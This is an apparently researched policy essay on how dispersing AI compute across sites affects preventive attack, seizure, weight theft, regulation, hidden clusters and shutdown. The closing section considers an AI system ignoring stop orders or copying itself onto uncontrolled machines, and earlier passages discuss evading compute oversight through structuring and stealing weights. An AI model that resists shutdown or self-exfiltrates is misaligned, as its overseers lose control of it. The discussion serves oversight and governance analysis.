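A state that expects its rival to disperse its compute has to choose between attacking soon and perhaps losing the chance. Burdette and Demelash point out in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that either side could be tempted to attack, since a state might go to war to gain the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival.

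Suppose that q is the chance that the rival will eventually make a bid for dominance, D is the cost of being dominated, and W is the cost of a strike, including retaliation. The state can strike now, or wait and strike only if the bid comes. Striking now is better if:

q × D × (chance of success now − chance of success later) > (1 − q) × W

The table assumes a 30 percent chance of a bid. The last two columns show how bad domination must be, as a multiple of how bad the strike is, before each choice makes sense.

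| Rival's compute | Success now | Success later | To carry out a strike after a bid | To strike now instead of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, with a bid easy to notice | 80% | 80% | 1.25 times | Never |
| Concentrated, with a 40% chance of noticing too late | 80% | 48% | 2 times | 7 times |
| About to disperse | 80% | 20% | 5 times | 4 times |
| Already dispersed | 20% | 20% | 5 times | Never |

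The probabilities are invented, but the pattern supports part of each side's case. The threat of sabotage is most believable when compute is concentrated in plain view, and a state that can safely wait has no reason to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to preserve this situation. But if the state might notice a bid too late, the same concentration encourages an early attack. Arnold describes how this could spiral, with each government deciding to strike first because it fears the other is about to. Compute that is already dispersed removes the reason to hurry, as Mazarr wants, but it also makes the threat hard to believe.

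The risk of an early attack is highest in the third row, where a state might strike now but would not strike later. A government that announced a five-year plan to disperse its compute would give its rivals five years to consider attacking first. It might do better to disperse quickly, or as part of an agreement. Dispersal could be fast if low-bandwidth training proved good enough for leading models, because companies already own many data centers and would mostly need new software.

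Dispersal would not prevent every attack. Leaders who thought domination would end their state might consider it far more than five times as bad as a strike, and so attack for a one-in-five chance of success. But striking twenty sites would be worse for the attacker than striking one, and the table uses the same value for both.

An early strike may also cause the dispersal it was meant to prevent. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then developed ways of enriching uranium at several secret sites. American planners knew of only some of these sites when the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, and UN inspectors found others after the war. A state that lost its largest AI campus would have strong reason to spread its remaining chips across secret sites too.

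Abecassis wants states to set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Dispersal would help a state evade a limit on concentration but not one on chip production, because only a few factories make the chips. An early limit would also give states more time to respond, but they would have to give up some benefits of AI, and the limit could do little about chips already in use.

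Governments could also disperse their compute openly, by declaring their sites and letting inspectors in. This would make attacks based on a misunderstanding less likely, but rivals could no longer stop a project with a few strikes. Concentrating compute keeps that option open to rivals, but it exposes AI companies to attack in any war, whatever its cause. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it or force concessions. Drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf for reasons unrelated to a race to superintelligence.

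## Does dispersal make compute harder to seize?

Dispersal makes chips harder to seize if the sites are in several countries, but it makes a model's weights easier to steal. Dispersal makes little difference to a government with authority over the company that runs the sites, because one order to the head office covers all of them.

### What a captured site is worth

An army has to hold only one place to take all the chips on a single campus. If the same chips are spread over twenty sites, it has to hold all twenty, and operators at the other sites have time to erase the weights and shut down after the first attack. But an army that occupies a whole country gets every site in it, so spreading sites over several countries protects the chips much better than spreading them within one.

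A captor also needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and people who know how the site works. Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, with most of its staff still working there. By September all six reactors had stopped generating, after fighting repeatedly cut the plant's connections to the grid.

An AI campus is simpler to run than a nuclear plant, and a captor can move its chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone chips such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor about as wide as a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. Nvidia's GB200 chips come in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes. Epoch AI's figures for a 10-gigawatt design imply that a gigawatt campus would have about 5,100 of these racks, worth $15 billion and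 enough to fill around 350 trucks. The captor would then need another building with liquid cooling and a gigawatt of power, and the owner might be able to disable the chips remotely.

A captor without spare parts would lose computing capacity only slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years. The surviving chips would by then be far behind the newest ones, but a country under export controls might still want them.

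Cutting a captured site off from the others hinders training more than running a finished model. A site with a twentieth of the chips would need twenty times as long to complete the same training run alone, but it could run the finished model immediately.

Dispersal may even help ordinary thieves. A 20-megawatt site would have about 100 racks, worth $300 million, and seven trucks could carry them away. Such a site would probably have far fewer guards than a gigawatt campus.

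### Stargate UAE

Building abroad protects a developer from some dangers at home, such as a regional blackout, but puts some of the developer's compute under another government's control. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, has both effects. Stargate's American sites are due to have more than 9 gigawatts, so without the Emirati gigawatt OpenAI would lose only about a tenth of the program's planned capacity.

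The UAE could seize Stargate UAE without using soldiers. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner and OpenAI as the user. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the two sides fell out, G42 could stop honoring OpenAI's contract. Spreading the rest of the campus across the country, as is now planned, would not change this, because every site would still be under the same government.

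In 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that American officials might fear a national project taking over all the chips on the campus, especially if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented parts of it. Gulf governments could also freeze payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers, while the United States could withhold export licenses.

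As the chips arrive in the UAE, the United States will have less to withhold, at least until the UAE wants the next generation. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. That would take roughly 800,000 GB300 chips, more than twenty times the number approved, though American companies could bring in some under their own licenses. Until the chips are in place, the UAE has a strong reason to keep Washington satisfied.

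Outright seizure still seems unlikely. The UAE hosts American troops and has agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers, so it would have a lot to lose by seizing compute. A host is more likely to use what Brookings calls "structural leverage": it can press for concessions in a dispute because moving the compute elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Local law may also let a host government make companies disclose data or change how they operate.

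Lawyers have proposed some protections. Under a "data embassy" arrangement, data in an Emirati building would be subject to American jurisdiction. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* mentions such proposals from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that investment treaties let some foreign investors bring a claim against a state that damages their investment, depending on the treaty and the investor's nationality. Such a claim might bring compensation years later, but it would not get a training run back on schedule.

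### Every copy is a target

A thief can copy weights without removing anything, and the owner may never notice. The full copies that DiLoCo keeps at every site protect a model from being lost in an attack, but any one of them is enough for a thief. If each of n sites has the same independent chance p of losing its copy to a thief, then:

chance that someone steals the model = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes a 2 percent chance per site. The last column shows how secure each site would have to be to keep the total risk at 2 percent.

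| Sites with a full copy | Chance of theft | Chance per site that keeps the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 0.004% |

The sites would not really be independent, because an intruder with the operator's password could take the weights from twenty sites as easily as from one campus. Extra copies of the weights would not add to that danger, but they matter more for burglary, bribery and capture, which happen at a particular place.

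One encrypted backup on another continent, with the key stored somewhere else, would also protect a model from destruction without the need for twenty working copies. But chips have to decrypt the weights to train or run a model, so a thief might steal them from any active site.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard guide to this problem, defines five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. From level 2 upward, RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. It warns that strong protection elsewhere does not help if a less secure copy exists. If nineteen sites each have a 0.1 percent chance of theft and a twentieth has a 10 percent chance, the total risk is 11.7 percent, most of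 it from the weak site.

A thief who breaks in still has to get the data out, so RAND's level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast a system can send data. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether this works and how much it hinders legitimate use. At 0.5 megabits per second, a thief would need a year to send the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model. Employees could still use the model, because that rate allows about 15,000 tokens of text per second.

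Training across sites is incompatible with such a limit. Even with 4-bit compression, Google's simulated run across eight data centers needed more than a thousand times as much bandwidth as the limit allows, and for a far smaller model. Theft would also be harder to spot, because in a system like the one in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, pieces of the model routinely leave every site.

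Since 2024 the advice has become stricter. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft for level 5 requires every system that can directly access the most sensitive weights to be in a "weight enclave", which must be in a single facility and cap outgoing data. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. They concede that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules.

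One speculative workaround in the draft is reinforcement learning in which couriers carry updates between sites on physical media once a day. Daily exchanges are probably too infrequent for pretraining. At 20 seconds per step, each site would run 4,320 local steps between exchanges, far more than the 1,000 that already hurt some small models. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could be secure enough to replace the couriers.

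Leading companies are well short of level 5, which RAND described in 2024 as "currently not possible". Thiergart's task force wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In an undated talk, *Security*, she estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. A capable state could therefore probably steal weights from a single campus too, and dispersal would worsen that weakness.

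An army that captures a working site could get the weights even more easily, unless the operator erases them or destroys the encryption keys before the soldiers arrive. Some chips can protect data while processing it, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial chips do not claim that this protects against physical attacks.

### Models that nobody holds whole

An operator can avoid keeping a full copy of the model at every site by splitting its layers between machines, as Pluralis Research does. Anyone who seized one site would get only a few layers, which are useless on their own.

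Pluralis's public training runs show that strangers' machines can train a split model, but they don't show that splitting it prevents someone from reassembling it. A machine that joins a run downloads its layers from another participant. Snewin puts this download at 2.4 gigabytes per layer for Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter model, including the optimizer's working data. Someone who got machines into every stage could collect all 32 layers, or about 77 gigabytes, in less than an hour at 200 megabits per second.

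A thief who copied layers at different moments would get them from slightly different versions of the model. That may not matter much, since Pluralis's own saved copies have the same flaw. Snewin writes that Pluralis saves each stage separately and wants to move the saved models into ordinary software for further training. Pluralis can therefore assemble the whole model. In its later 8-billion-parameter run, the first and last stages ran only on Pluralis's own machines. Volunteers could not have collected every layer, but a thief could still have tried to steal them from the company.

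Long considers spare copies of each piece of the model necessary in case participants leave, but these copies also make the model easier to steal. The table is for a hypothetical model split into 32 stages, with machines assigned to the stages at random.

| Machines per stage | Chance of losing a stage if each machine has a 50% chance of leaving | Chance that a thief with 10% of the machines has every stage |
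|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 0.003% | 1.6% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 85% |

Pluralis has proposed a defense in which the network keeps changing the form of the pieces. In a simplified case, two neighboring layers multiply their input x by the matrices W1 and W2. The network picks a random matrix R that has an inverse, and changes both layers:

W2 × W1 × x = (W2 × R^−1) × (R × W1) × x

The output stays the same, but the new first layer no longer fits the old second layer, so a thief who copied the layers at different times would have pieces that do not work together. The method cannot stop a thief who has a machine in every stage at the same time.

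### Orders to the operator

A government with authority over a company can seize its compute without capturing its sites or stealing its weights. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of most American railroads, an industry with property in every state. His administration ran them through their own managers and staff, compensated the owners, and returned the railroads in 1920.

President Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

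Congress has authorized the president to take over private facilities for some purposes. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, is milder and lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

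These laws are older than the cloud industry, so courts might have to decide whether a training run counts as goods or a data center as a communication facility. The Defense Production Act fits best because it covers services. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is broader and allows ministers to requisition property in an emergency. No government seems to have requisitioned a large AI data center yet.

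Such orders would reach far more compute than an army could capture, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, while the ten largest campuses hold only about a fifth of it. Whoever takes over an operator also gets its staff. In a follow-up to its work on model weights, RAND notes that a developer's insights into algorithms are spread across code, documents and people's heads, so a company cannot secure them by keeping them on a few servers. A thief with only the weights would get little of this knowledge.

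A government's authority is weaker at sites in other countries. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged a large share of its chips. The Chinese subsidiary told its employees they could ignore orders from the Dutch head office. Carmakers began running short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

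An AI company with campuses in several countries could split in the same way. No single government could be sure of controlling all of the company's compute, but each host government could seize the part on its own territory. If the sites were training together with DiLoCo, that part would include a full copy of the model.

In a network of many owners, whoever coordinates the training comes closest to having central control. A government that took over the validator in a run like Covenant-72B could decide whose contributions counted, but it could not make the participants stay. Those outside its territory could switch off their machines or start a new run with the copies of the model they already had.

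## Does dispersal make compute harder to govern or switch off?

A company that trains a model at twenty sites is about as easy to govern as one that uses a single campus, because most rules and orders apply to the company. Governing gets harder when many small owners share the training, or when someone is determined to hide it. A finished model is the hardest thing to switch off, because it can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

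### Why regulators look to compute

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power to build a large AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can change jobs or countries. Chips are easier to control because few organizations can afford a large cluster, which also draws a lot of power and shows up on satellite images.

The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. China is developing its own supply chain, but a government that watched a handful of factories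 would still see most new chips.

Regulators would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Training compute is a substitute measure that becomes less reliable every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, slightly less than was used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. Better algorithms could therefore undermine today's thresholds even if every chip stayed on a giant campus. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post that introduces a paper on enforcing AI treaties, raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, meaning a size below which training runs are too small to police.

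### Which rules depend on the site?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must evaluate the model for dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report safety incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

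These amounts are small by today's standards. At 30 percent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three hours and 10^26 in 32 hours. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU's figure.

MIRI's proposed treaty is much stricter. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP. Governments would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. At half of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered cluster could not do much training.

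| Rule | What triggers it | Who has to comply | Can a company avoid it just by using several sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP to train a model | The company that puts the model on the market | No |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP to train a model | The developer | No |
| US cluster reporting, 2023–25 | About 50,000 H100-equivalents in one data center | The cluster's owner | Yes |
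| MIRI treaty, training limits | More than 10^24 FLOP to train a model | Governments, for everyone in their territory | No |
| MIRI treaty, cluster register | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or working together | Governments, for everyone in their territory | No, but small sites are hard to find |
| US export controls | Supplying advanced chips or, in some cases, access to them | Sellers and data centers | No |

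The American rule on clusters is the only one in the table that fails merely because a company has several sites. It was part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it defined a cluster as machines in a single data center. The treaty avoids this gap by also counting chips as a cluster if they are networked to work on a task together. Splitting a banned training run among many small sites would still break the treaty, but inspectors would have to find the sites.

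Thresholds for total training compute count the work done at all sites. They are slightly stricter for dispersed training, because dispersed training usually takes more compute to produce an equally good model. In a network with many owners, it may be less clear who has to comply. EU guidance on joint projects points to the coordinator or the group as a whole, which would work for Covenant-72B but not for a network without a coordinator.

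### Proliferation, oversight and shutdown

Kryś and colleagues sort the dangers of dispersed training into three groups, one of which is proliferation. If more people can pool their chips, more of them can build capable models, which would matter most if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging this danger by how much dispersed training adds to what people can already do. It currently adds little, because the best internet-trained model was nearly three years behind the leading models when it came out.

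A customer could also escape oversight through "compute structuring", which means dividing a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. The name comes from banking, where structuring means splitting up deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Cloud companies could detect it by comparing their records, but Kryś and colleagues think work on checking customers' identities and monitoring their workloads is going too slowly.

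They also expect dispersal to weaken shutdown, because a network may have no single person or company that can stop it.

Kryś and colleagues also see advantages in networks with many owners. People could contribute private data to training without giving it to a company, and power over AI would be less concentrated. If no government can switch off a network, that also protects it from bad governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse the central facilities and monitoring in their treaty, but they think leaving superintelligence to a few people would be worse.

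### How urgent is the problem?

The compute researchers Heim and Pilz think governments need to watch only about a dozen companies. Transformer, which reported their view, adds that cloud companies could share information with the government to catch a customer who splits a training run among them. It expects oversight to stay this manageable only "for now", because a shift toward reinforcement learning could let developers do without the large sites and fiber projects that are easy to track.

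Epoch AI doubts that models trained over the internet will catch up with those of the leading companies this decade, but it points out that such training limits which models a government can regulate by watching large data centers. That limit matters a great deal for MIRI's treaty, whose ban starts at only about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, though it matters little for a law aimed at the leading models.

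Rahman (2026) is more worried. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that a determined, well-funded developer could probably exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site below every proposed reporting limit. Rahman works at MIRI, and an early summary by its Technical Governance Team, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), presents the research as a follow-up to MIRI's own treaty.

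The finding comes from a simulator whose formulas rest on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 replicas. Rahman extends them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues' tests with 96 replicas show that such extrapolations can be too optimistic. Rahman also concludes that hidden runs could produce models as capable as today's best, which seems too strong because the largest run in the study is 10^26 FLOP, perhaps a fiftieth of what the largest runs use now.

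Heim and Pilz could be right about companies that buy their chips openly, and Rahman could be right about a developer that has decided to break the rules. Neither the EU's law nor California's SB 53 gives a company much reason to break it. Complying with SB 53 mostly means publishing documents and reporting incidents, which is far cheaper than scattering and hiding a training run. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, would ban most of what the leading developers do today, so anyone who wanted to continue would have a strong motive to hide.

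### Finding hidden clusters

Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Epoch AI can miss 100-megawatt sites, which hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so Scher and colleagues are counting on intelligence agencies to find sites about a tenth of that size.

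Rahman rates six possible countermeasures and recommends the first four in the table. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
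| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and when the owner sells, moves or scraps it. It would work particularly well against dispersed training, which needs more chips than training on one campus to get the same result. Registering new chips would be fairly simple because so few factories make them, but tens of millions of H100-equivalents are already in use. If a registry missed 1 percent of a world stock of 30 million, 300,000 would be unaccounted for. On one campus, those 300,000 could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Newer training methods can also combine different kinds of chips, so old, unregistered ones would remain useful.

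**Location verification.** A chip could help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through fiber at 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometers away. Delays along the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The test can confirm that a chip is in the right region but not the right building, and its reliability depends on how well the secret key is protected. An update cannot add the feature to many chips already in use. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms on chips that could withstand a capable state, plus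 more time to install them. It would be a warning sign if many chips with the feature stopped replying at once.

Some proposals would limit what chips can do instead of where they are. One would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Rahman thinks this would block dispersed training, but low-communication methods are designed to avoid the need for fast links. These methods also weaken one of the treaty's safeguards, which is to connect chips with slow cables so that owners can run finished models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest this because training with the algorithms of 2025 needed much more bandwidth. Google's low-bandwidth training run across four regions suggests that inspectors should not rely on slow cables alone.

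Rules that count only a cluster's speed don't limit its memory, which determines how large a model it can hold. Rahman therefore wants governments to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The treaty's definition of a cluster now includes this limit. Rahman estimates that, under the limit, a hidden project would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model and would cost about 50% more.

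The limit is affecting more ordinary users as chips improve, although Rahman expects it to affect few. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1,400 gigabytes of memory and counts as 18 H100-equivalents, so it exceeds both of the treaty's limits by itself. Every participant with such a server in a run like Covenant-72B would have to register. Authorities would then have many more sites to check, most of them harmless.

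A government could afford costs that are 50 percent higher, so the larger number of sites helps investigators more than the added cost does. If investigators had a 1 percent chance of finding any given site during a training run, independently of the others, they would have an 18 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 sites and a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 100.

A project with many sites also needs more people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorized training. US rewards would do much less to expose a secret project run by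 another government, whose employees would risk far more by reporting it.

**Inspections.** New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 28 years to visit each of 500 small sites once. They would have to choose sites using other evidence, such as large chip purchases, which are easier to trace in a market economy than in a state-controlled one. A single successful visit could lead them to the rest of the network, but the other sites might keep training without the one they had found, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

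MIRI's draft treaty would forbid a country from keeping its AI chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and would require it to consolidate them if asked. *Article VIII* on the website If Anyone Builds It, from another version of the draft, would go further and restrict research into distributed training. That restriction would come late, since Google and others have already published the main methods. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies want these methods for ordinary reasons such as finding enough power and coping with broken chips.

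### Two American measures in 2026

Two measures from 2026 show how a government can control compute through its owners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government order about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people inside the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it did so late that evening.

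The Commerce Department had used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's AI models. It lifted the controls 18 days later, on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

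Anthropic rents compute on several campuses with different owners, but the government got a model withdrawn by sending the company one letter, without having to deal with any of the owners. The model had reached "hundreds of millions of people", in Anthropic's words. Anthropic's other models remained available.

The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it, even though the company disputed the reasons. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. The order stopped only the use of the two models, so Anthropic still had the weights and could go on training other models. If it had published the weights, as DeepSeek does, no order to the company could have recalled the copies.

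In November, the United States extended its chip controls to cover renting as well as shipping. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to use them remotely in other countries. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says its new rule is meant to close that route (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a license since November 19 if they are for a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

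The rule applies to the customer wherever the data center is, so a Chinese company that rents from data centers in five countries is covered in all five. It will be harder to apply if each data center supplies only a little compute, or if its operator does not know who ultimately owns the customer. This is the same problem of compute structuring, and it is more likely to arise with rented chips than with a company's own campuses.

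The same rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, mainly to stop them from being passed on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. American officials can therefore influence data centers abroad, but only while the owners want American chips. They have less influence over chips that are already installed, or over networks that use Huawei chips.

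### Stopping a training run

An operator can stop a training run at all of its sites from one office. If the government does not trust the operator, each additional site makes a shutdown more work, because officials have to visit every site or ask several power companies to disconnect them. They may also need help from foreign governments. A campus with its own gas turbines will keep running without the grid. Scher and colleagues list easier disabling as one advantage of consolidating chips.

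Training methods that tolerate failures also tolerate a partial shutdown. Decoupled DiLoCo handles a chip that officials have unplugged the same way as a broken one, and the run can continue with a single working group of chips. Switching off 90 percent of the chips would make the rest of the run take about ten times as long but would not end it. Switching off the central synchronizer first would be more effective, unless the operator has a spare.

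When a network's machines have many owners, nobody can switch them all off. But Covenant-72B had a validator and a single storage company, and a court order to either could have interrupted the run. Some developers want to remove such central points by having the machines coordinate directly and check one another's work. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no training network had fully achieved this, and that developers recognized the lack of an off switch as a problem but had no clear solution.

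If the network splits its model among members, officials can stop training by removing every machine that holds a particular part. Suppose again that a model has 32 parts, each held by 20 machines, and that officials close machines at random.

| Share of machines closed | Chance that the network loses a whole part |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 70% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 98% |

Shutting down half the machines would almost certainly fail, but shutting down nine tenths would almost certainly work. Even then, the remaining owners could start again if someone had saved a copy of the missing part.

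Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that conceals where payments come from, gives some idea of how hard dispersed training might be to stop. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022. Many people stopped using it, but nobody could switch it off. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. A training network would be easier to stop. Tornado Cash needs almost no computing power, while a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips, whose owners can be traced through their addresses and electricity bills and have valuable assets to lose.

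### Copies of a finished model

Once training is over, closing the sites that did it no longer removes the model. The weights are a file, and a model needs far less compute to run than to train. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. With N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens of later use, the two amounts of compute are equal when:

2 × N × T = 6 × N × D, so T = 3 × D

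DeepSeek v3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so generating about 44 trillion tokens with it would take as much compute as training it did. One copy producing 50 tokens per second would need 28,000 years to generate that many. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still very large. A well-equipped desktop computer can run a model of this size.

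Running a model for many users still takes a lot of hardware. DeepSeek v3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so a million copies, each producing 50 tokens per second, would need about 19,000 H100-equivalents if the chips ran at 10 percent of peak speed. Scher and colleagues would expect intelligence agencies to find a data center of that size. But the copies do not need to communicate with one another, so their owner could spread them across hundreds of buildings without the losses of dispersed training.

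Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights does not give everyone its full capabilities, since most people cannot afford to run it on a large scale. A government could still limit large-scale use through cloud companies and chip owners, but it would be very unlikely to find every copy.

Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. A treaty would then have to cover millions of ordinary computers, and the dispersal of training sites would be a minor problem by comparison.

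### An AI system that acts without authority

An AI system might ignore an instruction to stop, or copy itself to machines that its operator does not control. While every copy is on the operator's machines, the operator can cancel the system's passwords, cut its network connections and, if necessary, turn off the power. With more sites, the operator has more places to check for copies. The software that serves customers also tends to automatically replace any copy that stops working, so the operator has to disable this feature first or new copies will appear at other sites.

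A copy on someone else's machines is harder to stop, because the operator may not know where it is and has no right to switch it off. It would still need chips and electricity, and either money or stolen access to get them. One copy could run on very little, but running a million copies or training a more capable successor would take thousands of chips, and cloud companies could notice an unfamiliar customer on that scale. Registries and customer checks may therefore limit how much such a system could do, even if they cannot prevent an escape. They would be less effective in a peer-to-peer network that accepted anyone's work and paid in cryptocurrency.

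California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. SB 53, which became law a year later, has no such requirement. SB 1047's requirement would have been workable for a company with twenty campuses, which could keep a list of its copies and practice turning them off. It would not have applied to copies that had left the company's control.
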